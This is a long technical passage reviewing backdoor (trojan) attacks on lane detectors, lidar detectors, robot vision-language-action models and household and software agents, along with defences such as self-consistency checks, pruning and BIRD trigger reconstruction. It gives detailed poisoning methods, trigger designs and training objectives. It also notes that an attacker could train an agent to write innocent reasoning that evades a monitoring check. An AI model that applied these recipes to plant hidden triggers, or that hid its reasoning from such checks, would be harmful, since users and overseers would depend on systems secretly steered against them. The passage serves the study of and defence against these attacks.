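Lane detection is a harder target because the model has to output a particular set of false positions, and not just a piece of bad advice. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, developed an attack called DBALD that uses patches of mud and traffic cones. They assume an attacker who can alter the training data and knows which type of model the victim will use. The attack poisons each image in three steps:

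1. It finds the road surface and lists 100 to 400 places where a trigger could plausibly go.
2. It uses a network of the same type as the victim's to measure how strongly each pixel affects the training loss, and picks the most sensitive place.
3. It has a diffusion model draw the mud or cone there, in an area of 40 by 40 pixels. Two extra terms penalise changes to the lane markings and the surroundings.

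The attacker also alters the label, by removing all the lanes, rotating them by 9 degrees or shifting them by 60 pixels. For rotation and shifting, Liao and colleagues measured success as the share of predicted lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position. For removal, it was the share of lanes that disappeared. These are the results with mud on CULane, a large dataset of mostly urban driving, at a poisoning rate of 10%:

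| Lane model | Accuracy, no trojan | Accuracy with trojan, no trigger | Lanes removed | Lanes rotated | Lanes shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% | 74.2% | 81.7% | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| ADNet | 85.5% | 82.4% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| SCNN | 69.8% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| RESA | 79.0% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 76.9% |

The shift's success rate of 74.2% is close to the share of points LaneATT places correctly in normal use, about 75%, so the trojaned model follows the false lanes almost as accurately as real ones. The rotation figures are harder to interpret. Points near the centre of rotation hardly move, so a prediction of the real lane could also count as a success there, and the paper gives no score for an untampered model.

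The shift attack on LaneATT still succeeded 68.5% of the time with the trigger at random places on the road, so choosing the most sensitive position helped less than might be expected. Poisoning 177 images, or 1% of the training set, was enough for the attack to succeed 64.3% of the time.

Liao and colleagues then photographed real cones and mud on closed roads. The trojan shifted 57% of lane points in 100 photographs with cones and 62% in 50 photographs with mud. Both figures are lower than the 74.2% on edited images, perhaps partly because the model had never trained on pictures from those roads. Simulated rain, blur and partial obstruction reduced the cone figure further, to between 45% and 49%.

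On edited images, the success rate of the mud trigger fell from 74.5% in normal conditions to 67.4% at night, while that of cones, which are easier to see in the dark, fell only from 74.2% to 70.1%. Shrinking the mud from 40 by 40 pixels to 10 by 10 cut its success rate to 32.2%. With the camera from the lane example, a 70-centimetre cone is 40 pixels tall at about 25 metres and 10 pixels tall at about 100. If distance weakens the trigger as much as shrinking it did, the attack would work mainly at close range, when a fast car is only a second or so from passing the cone.

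Like other in-distribution triggers, a cone can also appear by chance. CULane has 129 images with cone-like shapes, and the attack discards any generated trigger that looks too much like them. Liao and colleagues still report a false alarm rate of 8.2% on a dataset without triggers. Inspecting the training images may not reveal the attack. When the researchers used a vision-language model to check 100 poisoned images for anomalies, it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

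### Making a trigger for lidar

A lidar measures distance and records how brightly each laser pulse returns. A trigger that looks right on camera may therefore fail because its material reflects laser light differently than the attacker simulated. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) chose the material first and then tried to simulate its reflections.

In one attack, the attacker poisons a public lidar dataset without access to the victim's model or training process. The trigger is an 8-by-12-inch metal plate, coated with titanium dioxide paint and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. The attacker puts it on a car's rear window, where it stands out because glass returns few laser points. When the plate is present, the trojaned detector draws a smaller bounding box around the car or none at all.

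To choose the material, Chaturvedi and colleagues scored candidates with an optical model that gave 20% of the weight to mirror-like reflection and 80% to diffuse reflection, which scatters light in many directions. A mirror-like surface returns a strong signal only when it faces the sensor almost directly. They then tested real plates and printed paper copies outdoors:

| Material | Score from the optical model | Attack success outdoors |
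|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 0.26 | 95.9% |
| Aluminium | 0.21 | 37.3% |
| Copper | 0.20 | 78.4% |
| Paper | 0.17 | 46.1–51.0% |

The model picked the best material but was a poor guide to the others. It ranked aluminium second, and aluminium did worst.

The next step was to simulate the plate in the training data. A standard formula for rough surfaces gives the reflected brightness, but it depends on angles that the attacker doesn't know in advance. Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the two angular terms with their averages, 1/π and 4/3, which leaves

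$$R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and A and B depend only on its roughness. With the paper's values for titanium dioxide, R is about 0.26 from every direction. This is a rough approximation because it averages over all horizontal directions. A lidar's laser and detector sit close together, so the light it measures returns almost the way it came.

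Laser beams spread out with distance, so fewer of them hit a distant plate. The simulated trigger keeps its real size, but the number of points along each side is inversely proportional to the distance, down to a set minimum. A plate twice as far away gets about a quarter as many points.

With 15% of the training data poisoned, the attack had success rates of 90% to 94% on three lidar detectors and 95.9% on MVX-Net, which combines lidar with a camera. Two earlier attacks had success rates between 34% and 50% on the lidar detectors. Chaturvedi and colleagues had adapted these to use the same plate, which may have put them at a disadvantage, since one of them originally relied on a large object on the car's roof. Under these earlier attacks, the detectors' average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds objects, stayed between 71% and 87% when the plate was present, which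 helps to rule out the possibility that the plate alone hides a car.

The real-world dataset contains about 500 samples, but the main results seem to come from far fewer. Every success rate for shrinking boxes on MVX-Net matches a whole number of samples out of 49. For example, 95.9% is 47 of 49. The rates for three viewing angles, 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42%, fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, and these denominators add up to 49. The fractions suggest that the paper counted successful samples, although it defines success for this attack as the proportion by which the boxes shrink.

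The small sample matters most for the paper's central claim, that physically accurate brightness makes the trigger work. On MVX-Net, the attack succeeded 91.8% of the time when the simulated points had random brightness values, only two samples fewer than with the reflectance formula. It succeeded 79.6% of the time with a fixed brightness of 0.5 and 81.6% with brightness left out. Random values may work because they train the detector to recognise the plate at any brightness. Varying the patches helped DGBA in a similar way on a real robot, so an attacker may be able to vary the trigger's appearance during training instead of simulating some of its physics accurately.

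The evidence for the distance adjustment is stronger. With it, the attack succeeded in 100% of cases at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at long range, compared with 69%, 30% and 69% without it.

Making the detector miss a car was harder when it also used a camera. The attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on one lidar-only detector, VoxelNet, but 58.3% of the time on MVX-Net, which uses both lidar and a camera. The attack doesn't change the camera images, so they probably helped MVX-Net keep detecting the car. A second sensor may therefore offer some protection against missed objects, but it did little to stop the bounding boxes from shrinking.

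### Tests with a moving car

Ni, Liao and Chaturvedi and their colleagues all tested models on individual images or lidar scans. This is open-loop testing, in which the model's output doesn't affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car, which changes the next input, and researchers can count collisions.

A trigger's success rate on single frames predicts collisions poorly. If the vehicle's tracking software drops an object only after the detector misses it in five consecutive frames, the trigger has to work in all five. If each miss were independent, a trigger that removed the object from 95.3% of frames would succeed in about 79% of five-frame runs, and one that removed it from 58.3% of frames would succeed in about 7%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring frames show the trigger from nearly the same angle, so the second figure could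 be much higher. An open-loop test can't establish whether the misses would cause a collision.

The choice of images matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 75% of the validation scenes in nuScenes, the dataset behind Ni and colleagues' street images, show straight driving without interaction with other traffic. Safety2Drive, their own benchmark, runs closed-loop scenarios in CARLA, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor

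$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is their severity. Hitting one pedestrian has a severity of 1, so it halves the score.

The benchmark includes a trojan that makes a camera-based detector report objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake for no reason. With 30% of the training data poisoned, the detector's average precision fell from 0.809 to 0.517 across eight types of scenario. It fell from 0.736 to 0.160 when the road contained a stationary obstacle, but hardly changed when another car cut in.

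These figures measure only the detector. The paper gives driving scores for four complete driving systems but doesn't report a trojan in any of them. The robot tests of Daze and DGBA were closed-loop, but in both the trojan was in the policy that chose the robot's movements.

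## Trojans in agents built on pretrained language models

Newer robot policies put perception and control into one network instead of separate modules. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model trained on large collections of images and text. Developers then fine-tune it to turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, a widely used open-source example, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations on real robots.

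### Learning from demonstrations

The movement at each step is usually a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts the bins one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Training makes the demonstrator's action a* more likely, given the image v and the instruction l:

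$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log f_\theta(a^*_i \mid v_i, l_i)$$

This formula contains no reward, so the attacker doesn't have to outweigh whatever the agent loses later by obeying the trigger, as someone who poisons rewards does. A model that learns by imitation copies the recorded action even if it ruins the task, so the attacker can add demonstrations in which the trigger is visible and the arm does something else. A dataset supplier can add such demonstrations, and an outsourced trainer can also change the formula.

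It is harder to make the robot complete a whole task the attacker chooses. The arm has to act correctly for many steps in a row, and small errors can take it to positions that the few poisoned demonstrations didn't cover.

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tasks. The success rates below are published figures for models without a trojan. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures as a baseline. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at once.

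| Suite | What it tests | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Spatial relations | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | Different objects | 88.4% | 98.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Different goals | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-10 (or Long) | Long tasks with several stages | 53.7% | 94.5% |

### Making the robot fail

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack meant only to make the robot fail. It assumes that the attacker is an outsourced trainer who can change the training data and the loss function but not the architecture. The attacker divides the model into a perception module that turns the input into a list of numbers called features, a backbone that processes the features, and an action module, then trains the model in two stages.

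The first stage changes how the perception module represents the trigger. The attacker keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $f_{ref}$, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f_\theta(x_i) - f_{ref}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an ordinary input and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the same input with the trigger. The first term keeps the features of ordinary inputs where they were, and the second pushes the features of triggered inputs away from them. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, fell from 0.98 before this stage to 0.21 after it.

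In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the other two parts on clean demonstrations. These parts never encounter the triggered features, so they never learn how to respond to them. When the trigger appears, the arm starts out normally, then drifts off its path and misses the object, even though the attacker never showed the model a bad action.

With a block of pixels as the trigger, the trojaned OpenVLA models completed 95.0% to 96.7% of tasks when it was absent and none when it was present. With a red mug or a red stick as the trigger, they completed at most 5% of the tasks in any suite when the object was in view.

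The reported attack success rate on LIBERO-10 is 98.2%, although the robot failed every triggered episode. The difference comes from the definition:

$$ASR = \min\left(1,\; \left(1 - \frac{S_{trigger}}{S^0_{trigger}}\right)\cdot\frac{S_{clean}}{S^0_{clean}}\right)$$

S is the trojaned model's task success rate, and S⁰ is the rate for a model without the trojan. The first factor is 1 here, so the result is 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. It is 1.8 points short of 100% because of a small loss of clean performance. In other tables in the paper, the baseline for the same suite is 95.0% and the result is 100%. The task success rates in the main table all match whole numbers of episodes out of 60, so the difference between 95.0% and 96.7% is probably one episode.

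The trojan also survived further training. A model trained on one suite of tasks could do none of the tasks in the other suites until the researchers fine-tuned it on them. After that, attack success averaged between 90.6% and 97.9% across the four suites. The lowest single figure, 71.2%, understates the trojan's effect. It equals the model's clean success rate of 70.0% divided by the baseline's 98.3%, so the robot still failed every time it saw the trigger.

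*BadVLA* argues that ordinary poisoning doesn't work on these models. Its two comparison attacks, one of which paired the trigger with random actions, left the robots unable to do any task, even without the trigger. Later papers have planted trojans by adding poisoned demonstrations and kept clean performance high, so the failures probably reflect those two attacks more than poisoning in general.

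### A drift too small to notice

One of the later attacks needs only a few altered demonstrations. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, exploit the fact that many robot policies predict a chunk of K movements at once and carry them out without looking at the camera again. Each movement is relative to the last position, so errors add up. If the attacker adds an error $\delta_i$ to each step, the arm ends the chunk off course by

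$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i$$

An error of 1 millimetre per step becomes 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 steps, which is enough to miss a cup.

The attacker alters one demonstration per task, about 2% of the data, and doesn't need access to the model. When the gripper comes within 15 centimetres of the object, a small red dot appears in the image and the recorded movements begin to drift. The altered movement is

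$$u'_t = u_t + \alpha\, d\, S(\tau), \qquad S(\tau) = 6\tau^5 - 15\tau^4 + 10\tau^3$$

where d is the direction of the drift, α is its scale, and τ runs from 0 to 1 during the attack. S rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. Because its average value is one half, a drift lasting T steps moves the arm by about α‖d‖T/2.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on two models in LIBERO. They measured the attack's success as the relative fall in the task success rate when the trigger was present. On VLA-Adapter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the robot completed 95.3% of tasks without the trigger, and the relative fall was 93.2%, which implies that it completed about 6.5% with the trigger. Results on the larger model π0 were similar. The attack became much more effective when the researchers increased the chunk from one step to four, which supports their explanation of why it works.

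The evidence that the drift is hard to detect is weaker. Xu and colleagues argue that S adds no velocity or acceleration at either end of the attack, so a filter that looks for jerky motion would let the demonstration through. Their argument requires S to describe the arm's position, but in the formula S is part of the movement per step, which is a velocity. The added velocity is therefore greatest at the end of the attack and then disappears abruptly, so the drift begins smoothly but may end with the kind of jolt it was designed to avoid. The main experiments don't test the drift against a motion filter or include a real robot.

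### Robots that fail without an attack

Measuring an attack by how often the robot fails can make it look better than it is, because robots also fail unaided. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested several attacks on three models and scored those that disrupt a task by

$$ASR_u = 1 - S_{trigger}$$

Under this definition, an unattacked robot that completes 20% of its tasks has an "attack success rate" of 80%. SpatialVLA, one of the three models, completed only 14% to 23% of the LIBERO-10 tasks when it carried one of the paper's own trojans and no trigger was present. BadVLA's score of 100% on that model and suite is therefore only modest evidence that the trigger did anything. Li and colleagues warn that they can't tell failures caused by an attack from failures caused by the model's limitations.

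Huang and colleagues provide the missing comparison by also measuring how often models without a trojan fail when the trigger is in view. On the long tasks, OpenVLA failed 92.4% of the time with the BadVLA trojan and 56.0% without one. The trojan therefore cut the success rate from 44.0% to 7.6%, a reduction of about 83%. This is still a strong attack, but 83% is a fairer measure of it than 92.4%, which includes failures that would have happened without the trojan.

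Dividing by the normal success rate, as *BadVLA* and *SILENT DRIFT* do, corrects for most of this, but it doesn't show whether the attacker controls what the robot does. A robot that drops a cup at random and one that carries it to a place the attacker chose both count as failures, though the second could be far more dangerous.

### Making the robot do a chosen task

Some attacks make the agent take a single action chosen by the attacker. TabVLA, for example, makes the gripper open when the trigger appears. Huang and colleagues group DropVLA with TabVLA among attacks that disrupt a task or manipulate individual actions without making the agent complete another task.

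BackdoorVLA, the attack that Li and colleagues introduced, makes the robot carry out a whole sequence. The attacker takes 4% of the demonstrations and makes three changes to each:

- adds an object to the scene, such as a popcorn container
- inserts the phrase "\*magic\*" into the instruction
- replaces the recorded movements with those of another task

Success requires the robot to complete the attacker's sequence, so ordinary incompetence now lowers the score. These are the results when both the object and the phrase were present:

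| Suite | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 87.8% | 56.7% | 81.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.0% | 53.3% | 82.2% | 75.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92.2% | 44.4% | 10.0% | 48.9% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.2% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 28.1% |

The low average on LIBERO-10 has more than one cause. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of these tasks without the trigger, so it could hardly have done much better for the attacker. OpenVLA completed 76.6%, so in its case the trojan itself was weak. Li and colleagues think there were too few poisoned demonstrations to cover such varied tasks. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased OpenVLA's figure with the trigger from 19.2% to 49.4%, which supports this explanation.

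The results for π0-fast are less certain than the table suggests. A second table in the paper lists the model's average across the four suites as 43.2% instead of 48.2%, for the same attack and poisoning rate.

The phrase was a more effective trigger than the object. Averaged over all models and suites, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time with the phrase alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA followed the attacker's sequence in every episode with the phrase but only 5.3% of the time with the object. The weaker trigger is often easier to use, because an attacker can leave an object on a table without changing what a user types. However, defences that clean only the image, such as visual-token reconstruction, do not remove a trigger in the instruction.

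Li and colleagues also tried the attack on a real Franka arm, with a blue cube as the object. The arm carried out the attacker's sequence 50% of the time and completed 60% of its normal tasks. In simulation, adding a protective sentence to the instruction reduced the attack's success rate to zero but also stopped the robot from completing any normal task. A separate language model that screened instructions for triggers reduced the rate on OpenVLA from 75.4% to 54.7%.

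### One poisoned demonstration in a hundred

GoBA, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, uses only a physical object as the trigger and leaves the instruction alone. When the object appears, the robot heads for the wrong target or takes something to the wrong place. Huang and colleagues compared GoBA and BackdoorVLA with their own attack when each could poison only 1% of demonstrations. They adapted both earlier attacks to the same trigger object and target movements. The robot was supposed to pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate:

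| Model | GoBA: robot failed its own task | GoBA: attacker's task completed | BackdoorVLA: attacker's task completed | Huang and colleagues: attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.2% | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 79.5% | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 73.9% | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% |

The first two columns show that failure and control can differ greatly. The robots with the earlier trojans nearly always approached the trigger object, but many couldn't finish the job. On LIBERO-Spatial with OpenVLA-OFT, about half of all GoBA episodes failed between lifting the object and releasing it.

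Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model seeing too few poisoned examples to learn the whole sequence, and to the clean examples pulling its weights in other directions. When they trained on both kinds together, the two sets of updates conflicted 68% of the time.

Their attack deals with these problems in two stages. In the first, the attacker freezes the model and adjusts the trigger object's texture, position and size to draw the model's attention away from the original target and make the movements the attacker wants more likely. A differentiable renderer guides the search by calculating how each change to the object would alter the image.

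The second stage uses LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices alongside them. The attacker trains two sets of matrices, C on clean demonstrations and T on poisoned ones, so that the clean examples can't overwrite what the model learns from the poisoned ones. An extra step adjusts the updates to T if they would harm clean performance. The attacker then merges everything into one set of weights:

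$$W' = (I + T)(W + C)$$

W is the original weight matrix and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. The customer receives only W′, so there is no separate component to find or remove.

The first stage had the larger effect. On LIBERO-Spatial with OpenVLA-OFT, the full attack succeeded 86.4% of the time. The success rate fell to 20.4% with the original object, and to 68.8% when the attacker kept the optimised object but trained only one set of matrices.

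Someone who can run the second stage controls the fine-tuning and could usually poison as much data as they liked. The 1% limit matters more to a dataset supplier, who can't choose how the customer trains the model. For a supplier, 68.8% is probably a better guide than 86.4%, and even that depends on being able to optimise the object on a similar model. This is plausible when the customer starts from public weights.

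Huang and colleagues tested the attack on a real robot arm running π0.5, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. The trigger was a blue cup. In 80 trials with the cup, the robot failed its assigned task 72 times and put the cup on the plate 46 times, or 57.5%. When the cup was absent, it completed 60.0% of tasks, compared with 62.5% for a robot without the trojan.

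On the hardest task, moving a toy apple twice, the robot succeeded in 30% of normal trials but did what the attacker wanted in 70% of triggered ones. The attacker's task was simpler because it required moving only one object. High target rates and high failure rates can therefore partly reflect how easy or hard the tasks are.

Trojans can also have an off switch. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) trained models that misbehave only when several signals occur together and return to normal when the instruction contains a particular word. However, their demonstration on a real robot followed a script instead of using a trained model.

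### Household agents and objects seen from any angle

Other agents use a vision-language model to choose high-level steps, such as "pick up the mug", and leave the detailed movements to separate software. As such an agent moves around a home, it may see a trigger object from across the room, from above or half hidden behind a chair. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) planted trojans that respond to an object seen under these conditions.

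The attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it as an ordinary household assistant. The experiments used two simulated household environments. In VAB-OmniGibson, the attacker wants an agent that sees a knife to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the attacker wants an agent that sees a vase to pick it up and drop it on the floor.

Each poisoned example begins with a normal agent working on the user's task. When the trigger object first comes into view, a simple program takes over and carries out the attacker's plan. The researchers varied the scene, the task and the object's position, and trained the model on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples.

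This mixture taught the agent how to carry out the plan but not when. One model, InternVL3, behaved as if it had seen the vase in 81.3% of the EB-ALFRED episodes that didn't contain one.

Zhan and colleagues therefore added a second stage based on matched pairs. They replayed the same actions in the same scene with and without the object, so that the two examples differed only in the image. The model then learned to prefer the attacker's action $a_w$ over the normal action $a_l$ when the object was present, and the reverse when it was absent. The main part of the loss is

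$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w)}{\pi_{ref}(a_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l)}{\pi_{ref}(a_l)}\right)$$

Here $a_w$ is the action preferred for that image, $a_l$ is the other action, $\pi_{ref}$ is the model after the first stage, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of $a_w$ relative to $a_l$.

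| Model and environment | Normal tasks completed: fine-tuned without a trojan | Normal tasks completed: with trojan | Attacker's goal reached: first stage only | Attacker's goal reached: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 17% | 18% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, ALFRED | 32% | 34% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 19% | 23% | 46.5% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3, ALFRED | 24% | 26% | 69.0% | 80.8% |

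After the second stage, none of these agents activated the trojan in scenes without the object. The second stage couldn't replace the first. A version of Qwen2-VL that went through only the second stage recognised the knife almost perfectly but completed 3% to 4% of normal tasks.

The agents were much better at the attacker's task than at the user's, probably because the attacker's task was always the same. The attack success rates are meaningful because Zhan and colleagues checked whether the object ended up where the attacker wanted it. The evidence for stealth is weaker, because a trojan is easier to hide in an agent whose normal behaviour is unreliable, and few people would use an assistant that fails at least two-thirds of its tasks.

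A knife is also too common to be a good trigger for a real attack, since most kitchens contain several. The tests of normal behaviour used scenes without knives. The agents recognised knives in unusual places, such as bathrooms and gardens, where the trojan activated 92.3% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. They could run only the first stage, because the service didn't support preference training with images. The agent reached the attacker's goal in 32.4% of OmniGibson scenes and 55.8% of ALFRED scenes. The trojan activated falsely in 10% and 19.5% of normal scenes, respectively.

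### Software agents that browse and use tools

Language models also drive software agents that browse websites, query databases and call other programs. These agents read new text at every step, which gives an attacker many places to put a trigger.

*Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a trojan that needs several triggers in a fixed order. The first starts the attack, and the agent encounters the later ones in its environment as it works. This lets the attacker steer the agent over many steps and makes accidental activation less likely than with a single trigger. The paper reports success rates close to 100% and almost no false activations.

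The trojaned agents also did better at normal tasks and were harder to distract, apparently because the poisoned training data exposed them to more of the environment's randomness. A buyer who compared models by test scores might therefore prefer the trojaned one.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026) measures how often a trigger that enters an agent's planning, memory or tools persists into later steps. With a GPT-based agent, the trigger persisted in 43.58% of planning attacks, 77.97% of memory attacks and 60.28% of tool attacks. The rate may be highest for memory attacks because an agent can retrieve the same stored text many times.

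These percentages measure how often the trigger persists, not how often the agent does harm. They also cover more threats than trojans in a model's weights. As with indirect prompt injection, someone who can write to an agent's memory may not need to change the model.

### Asking the agent to check itself

If an agent explains its steps in writing, a defender can compare those explanations with its actions. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses the suspect agent itself to make two comparisons. The first checks whether each action matches the thought the agent wrote before it. In the second, the agent infers what instruction would have led to its thoughts and compares that instruction with the user's request.

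Suppose a user asks a database agent to count overdue orders, and a trojan makes it delete them. If the agent writes "I will count the overdue orders" but issues a delete command, the first check should catch the mismatch. If it writes "I will delete the overdue orders", the thought and the action agree, but the reconstructed instruction does not match the user's request. The paper reports that the defence reduced attack success by up to 90% on database tasks.

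The household agents in *BEAT* show why both checks are useful. After seeing the trigger, they sometimes wrote that a knife was present and that this satisfied the "KNIFE law", then followed the attacker's plan. Their actions matched their thoughts, so only the second check could raise an alarm. Anyone who read the log would probably notice the attack too.

A more careful attacker could train the agent to write innocent thoughts that fit both the request and the harmful action. If a user asks for running shoes and the trojan makes the agent always choose one seller, there may be no inconsistency to find. The defence also relies on the compromised model to judge itself, so an attacker who knows about the checks could train the model to pass them. It can't be applied directly to models such as OpenVLA, which turn images and instructions into movements without writing thoughts.

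## Removing a trojan from a trained model

A customer who finds or suspects a trojan can discard the model and train another. If that costs too much, the customer may try to remove the trojan and keep the model. The same weights store both the trojan and the model's useful skills, so a change strong enough to erase the trojan may also damage those skills.

### Scoring a removal

Reese and colleagues combine the two concerns in a score they call fidelity:

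$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{before} - ASR_{after}}{ASR_{before}} \times \frac{Accuracy_{after}}{Accuracy_{before}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. The first factor is the share of the trojan's effect that the method removed, and the second is the share of normal accuracy that the model kept. For language models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, replaces accuracy.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has an attack success rate of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, and two methods try to repair it:

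- Method A erases the trojan completely, but accuracy falls to 27%. Fidelity is 1 × 0.3 = 0.30.
- Method B lowers the attack success rate to 40% and accuracy to 81%. Fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Method B scores higher, although the trigger still works 40% of the time. Few people would accept either classifier in a car. Reese and colleagues leave users to decide how much remaining risk and lost accuracy to tolerate.

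The TrojAI tests also include clean models, because a defender often doesn't know whether a model has a trojan. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so a clean model that the method doesn't change scores 1. If half of the test models are clean, a method that does nothing averages 0.5.

The formula works poorly for agents because their returns can be negative. The reaching task in the Daze experiments had a normal return of −5.4. If a repair lowered that return to −10.8, the second factor would be 2, which would double the score even though the agent had become worse. The studies of agents below instead report performance with and without the trigger.

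### Fine-tuning on clean data

The easiest method is to train the model further on data the customer trusts. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but training without that knowledge may leave the trojan intact.

Consider a unit in the network whose output h is above zero only when the trigger is in view. It feeds the next layer through a weight v. If z is the total input to the unit it feeds, the gradient of the training loss L is

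$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

During training on clean data, h is 0, so the gradient for v is 0 and v stays as the attacker left it. The weights leading into the unit don't change either if it uses ReLU, a common function that outputs zero for every negative input.

Real trojans are rarely this separate from the rest of the network, so fine-tuning can weaken them slightly, as it did with SCAB in the game Surround. Weight decay also slightly shrinks every weight at each update, including the weights of idle units. But with a typical learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, 100,000 updates would shrink an idle weight by only about 10%.

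*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned trojaned agents in clean environments as a baseline for its own method. In Breakout, this made the agents slightly better players but did not remove their trojans. The average score rose from 298 to 317 without the trigger, and only from 8.0 to 10.6 with it. Even complete retraining may fail against TrojanentRL, because the tampered software component that planted the trojan will still be there.

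### Removing idle units

Fine-pruning is meant to remove the units that fine-tuning misses. The defender runs the model on clean inputs, records how active each unit is and removes the least active ones. The unit in the example above would be among the first removed. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining units to recover any lost skill.

Pruning the units that are idle on clean inputs removes a trojan only if the trojan uses separate units from the normal task. If they share units, those units will be active on clean inputs and pruning will leave them in place. An attacker who expects pruning can force them to share by removing the idle units first and planting the trojan in those that remain. Triggers made of ordinary objects may also lead to sharing, even if the attacker didn't plan it. For example, a cross of lava squares probably activates units that the agent already uses to avoid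 lava.

Pruning can also remove useful units, because a unit that responds to a child running into the road may be as inactive during testing as one that responds to a trigger. This problem especially affects agents, since the situations where mistakes are most serious are often rare.

The results so far are poor. In the *TrojanWorld* experiments, pruning and retraining weakened the trojan but didn't remove it.

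### BIRD: reconstructing the trigger from the agent's values

A defender who could reconstruct the trigger could show it to the agent during retraining and let untampered rewards correct the agent's response. Chen and colleagues try to do this using the trained policy, its value function and a clean copy of the environment. They don't need to know the trigger in advance or have access to the original training.

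Their method relies on a side effect of the attack. An attacker who pays high rewards for obeying the trigger also teaches the value function that triggered states are valuable. BIRD therefore searches for a small change Δ to the observation that raises the agent's own estimate of its return:

$$\max_\Delta \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q_\pi(s+\Delta, a)\Big] - \lambda_1 \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 R(\Delta)$$

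The first penalty keeps the change small. The second, R, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours a solid patch over scattered dots. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

The search will find some pattern in a clean agent too, so the defender then tests the pattern by running the agent with and without it. The defender divides the change in actual return by the largest difference possible in that environment. A clean agent should do no worse with the pattern, but a trojaned agent predicts a high return and gets a low one. Chen and colleagues flag a policy if this ratio is −0.9 or lower.

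The test used five trojaned and five clean policies for each task. The F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed trojans, was 1.0 on Space Invaders and 0.909 on Q\*bert, which corresponds to one false alarm. On You Shall Not Pass, where the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, it was 0.667, the same score a defender would get by flagging all ten policies.

To remove the trojan, Chen and colleagues first tried retraining the agent with the reconstructed trigger present and untampered rewards. The agent learned to ignore the reconstruction, but the real trigger, which looked slightly different, often still worked. They then noticed that the two patterns strongly activated many of the same units. BIRD therefore sets the 10 to 30 units most active under the reconstructed trigger to zero before it retrains the whole policy.

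During retraining, BIRD limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies on clean states. This measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and keeping it small helps preserve the original skill. The table shows average scores or winning rates, with the real trigger present at every step in the last two columns:

| Task | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
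|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 320 | 8 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 529 | 19 | 543 |
| Q\*bert | 13,488 | 13,389 | 150 | 12,694 |
| StarCraft team (COMA algorithm) | 93.0% | 89.2% | 1.3% | 90.7% |
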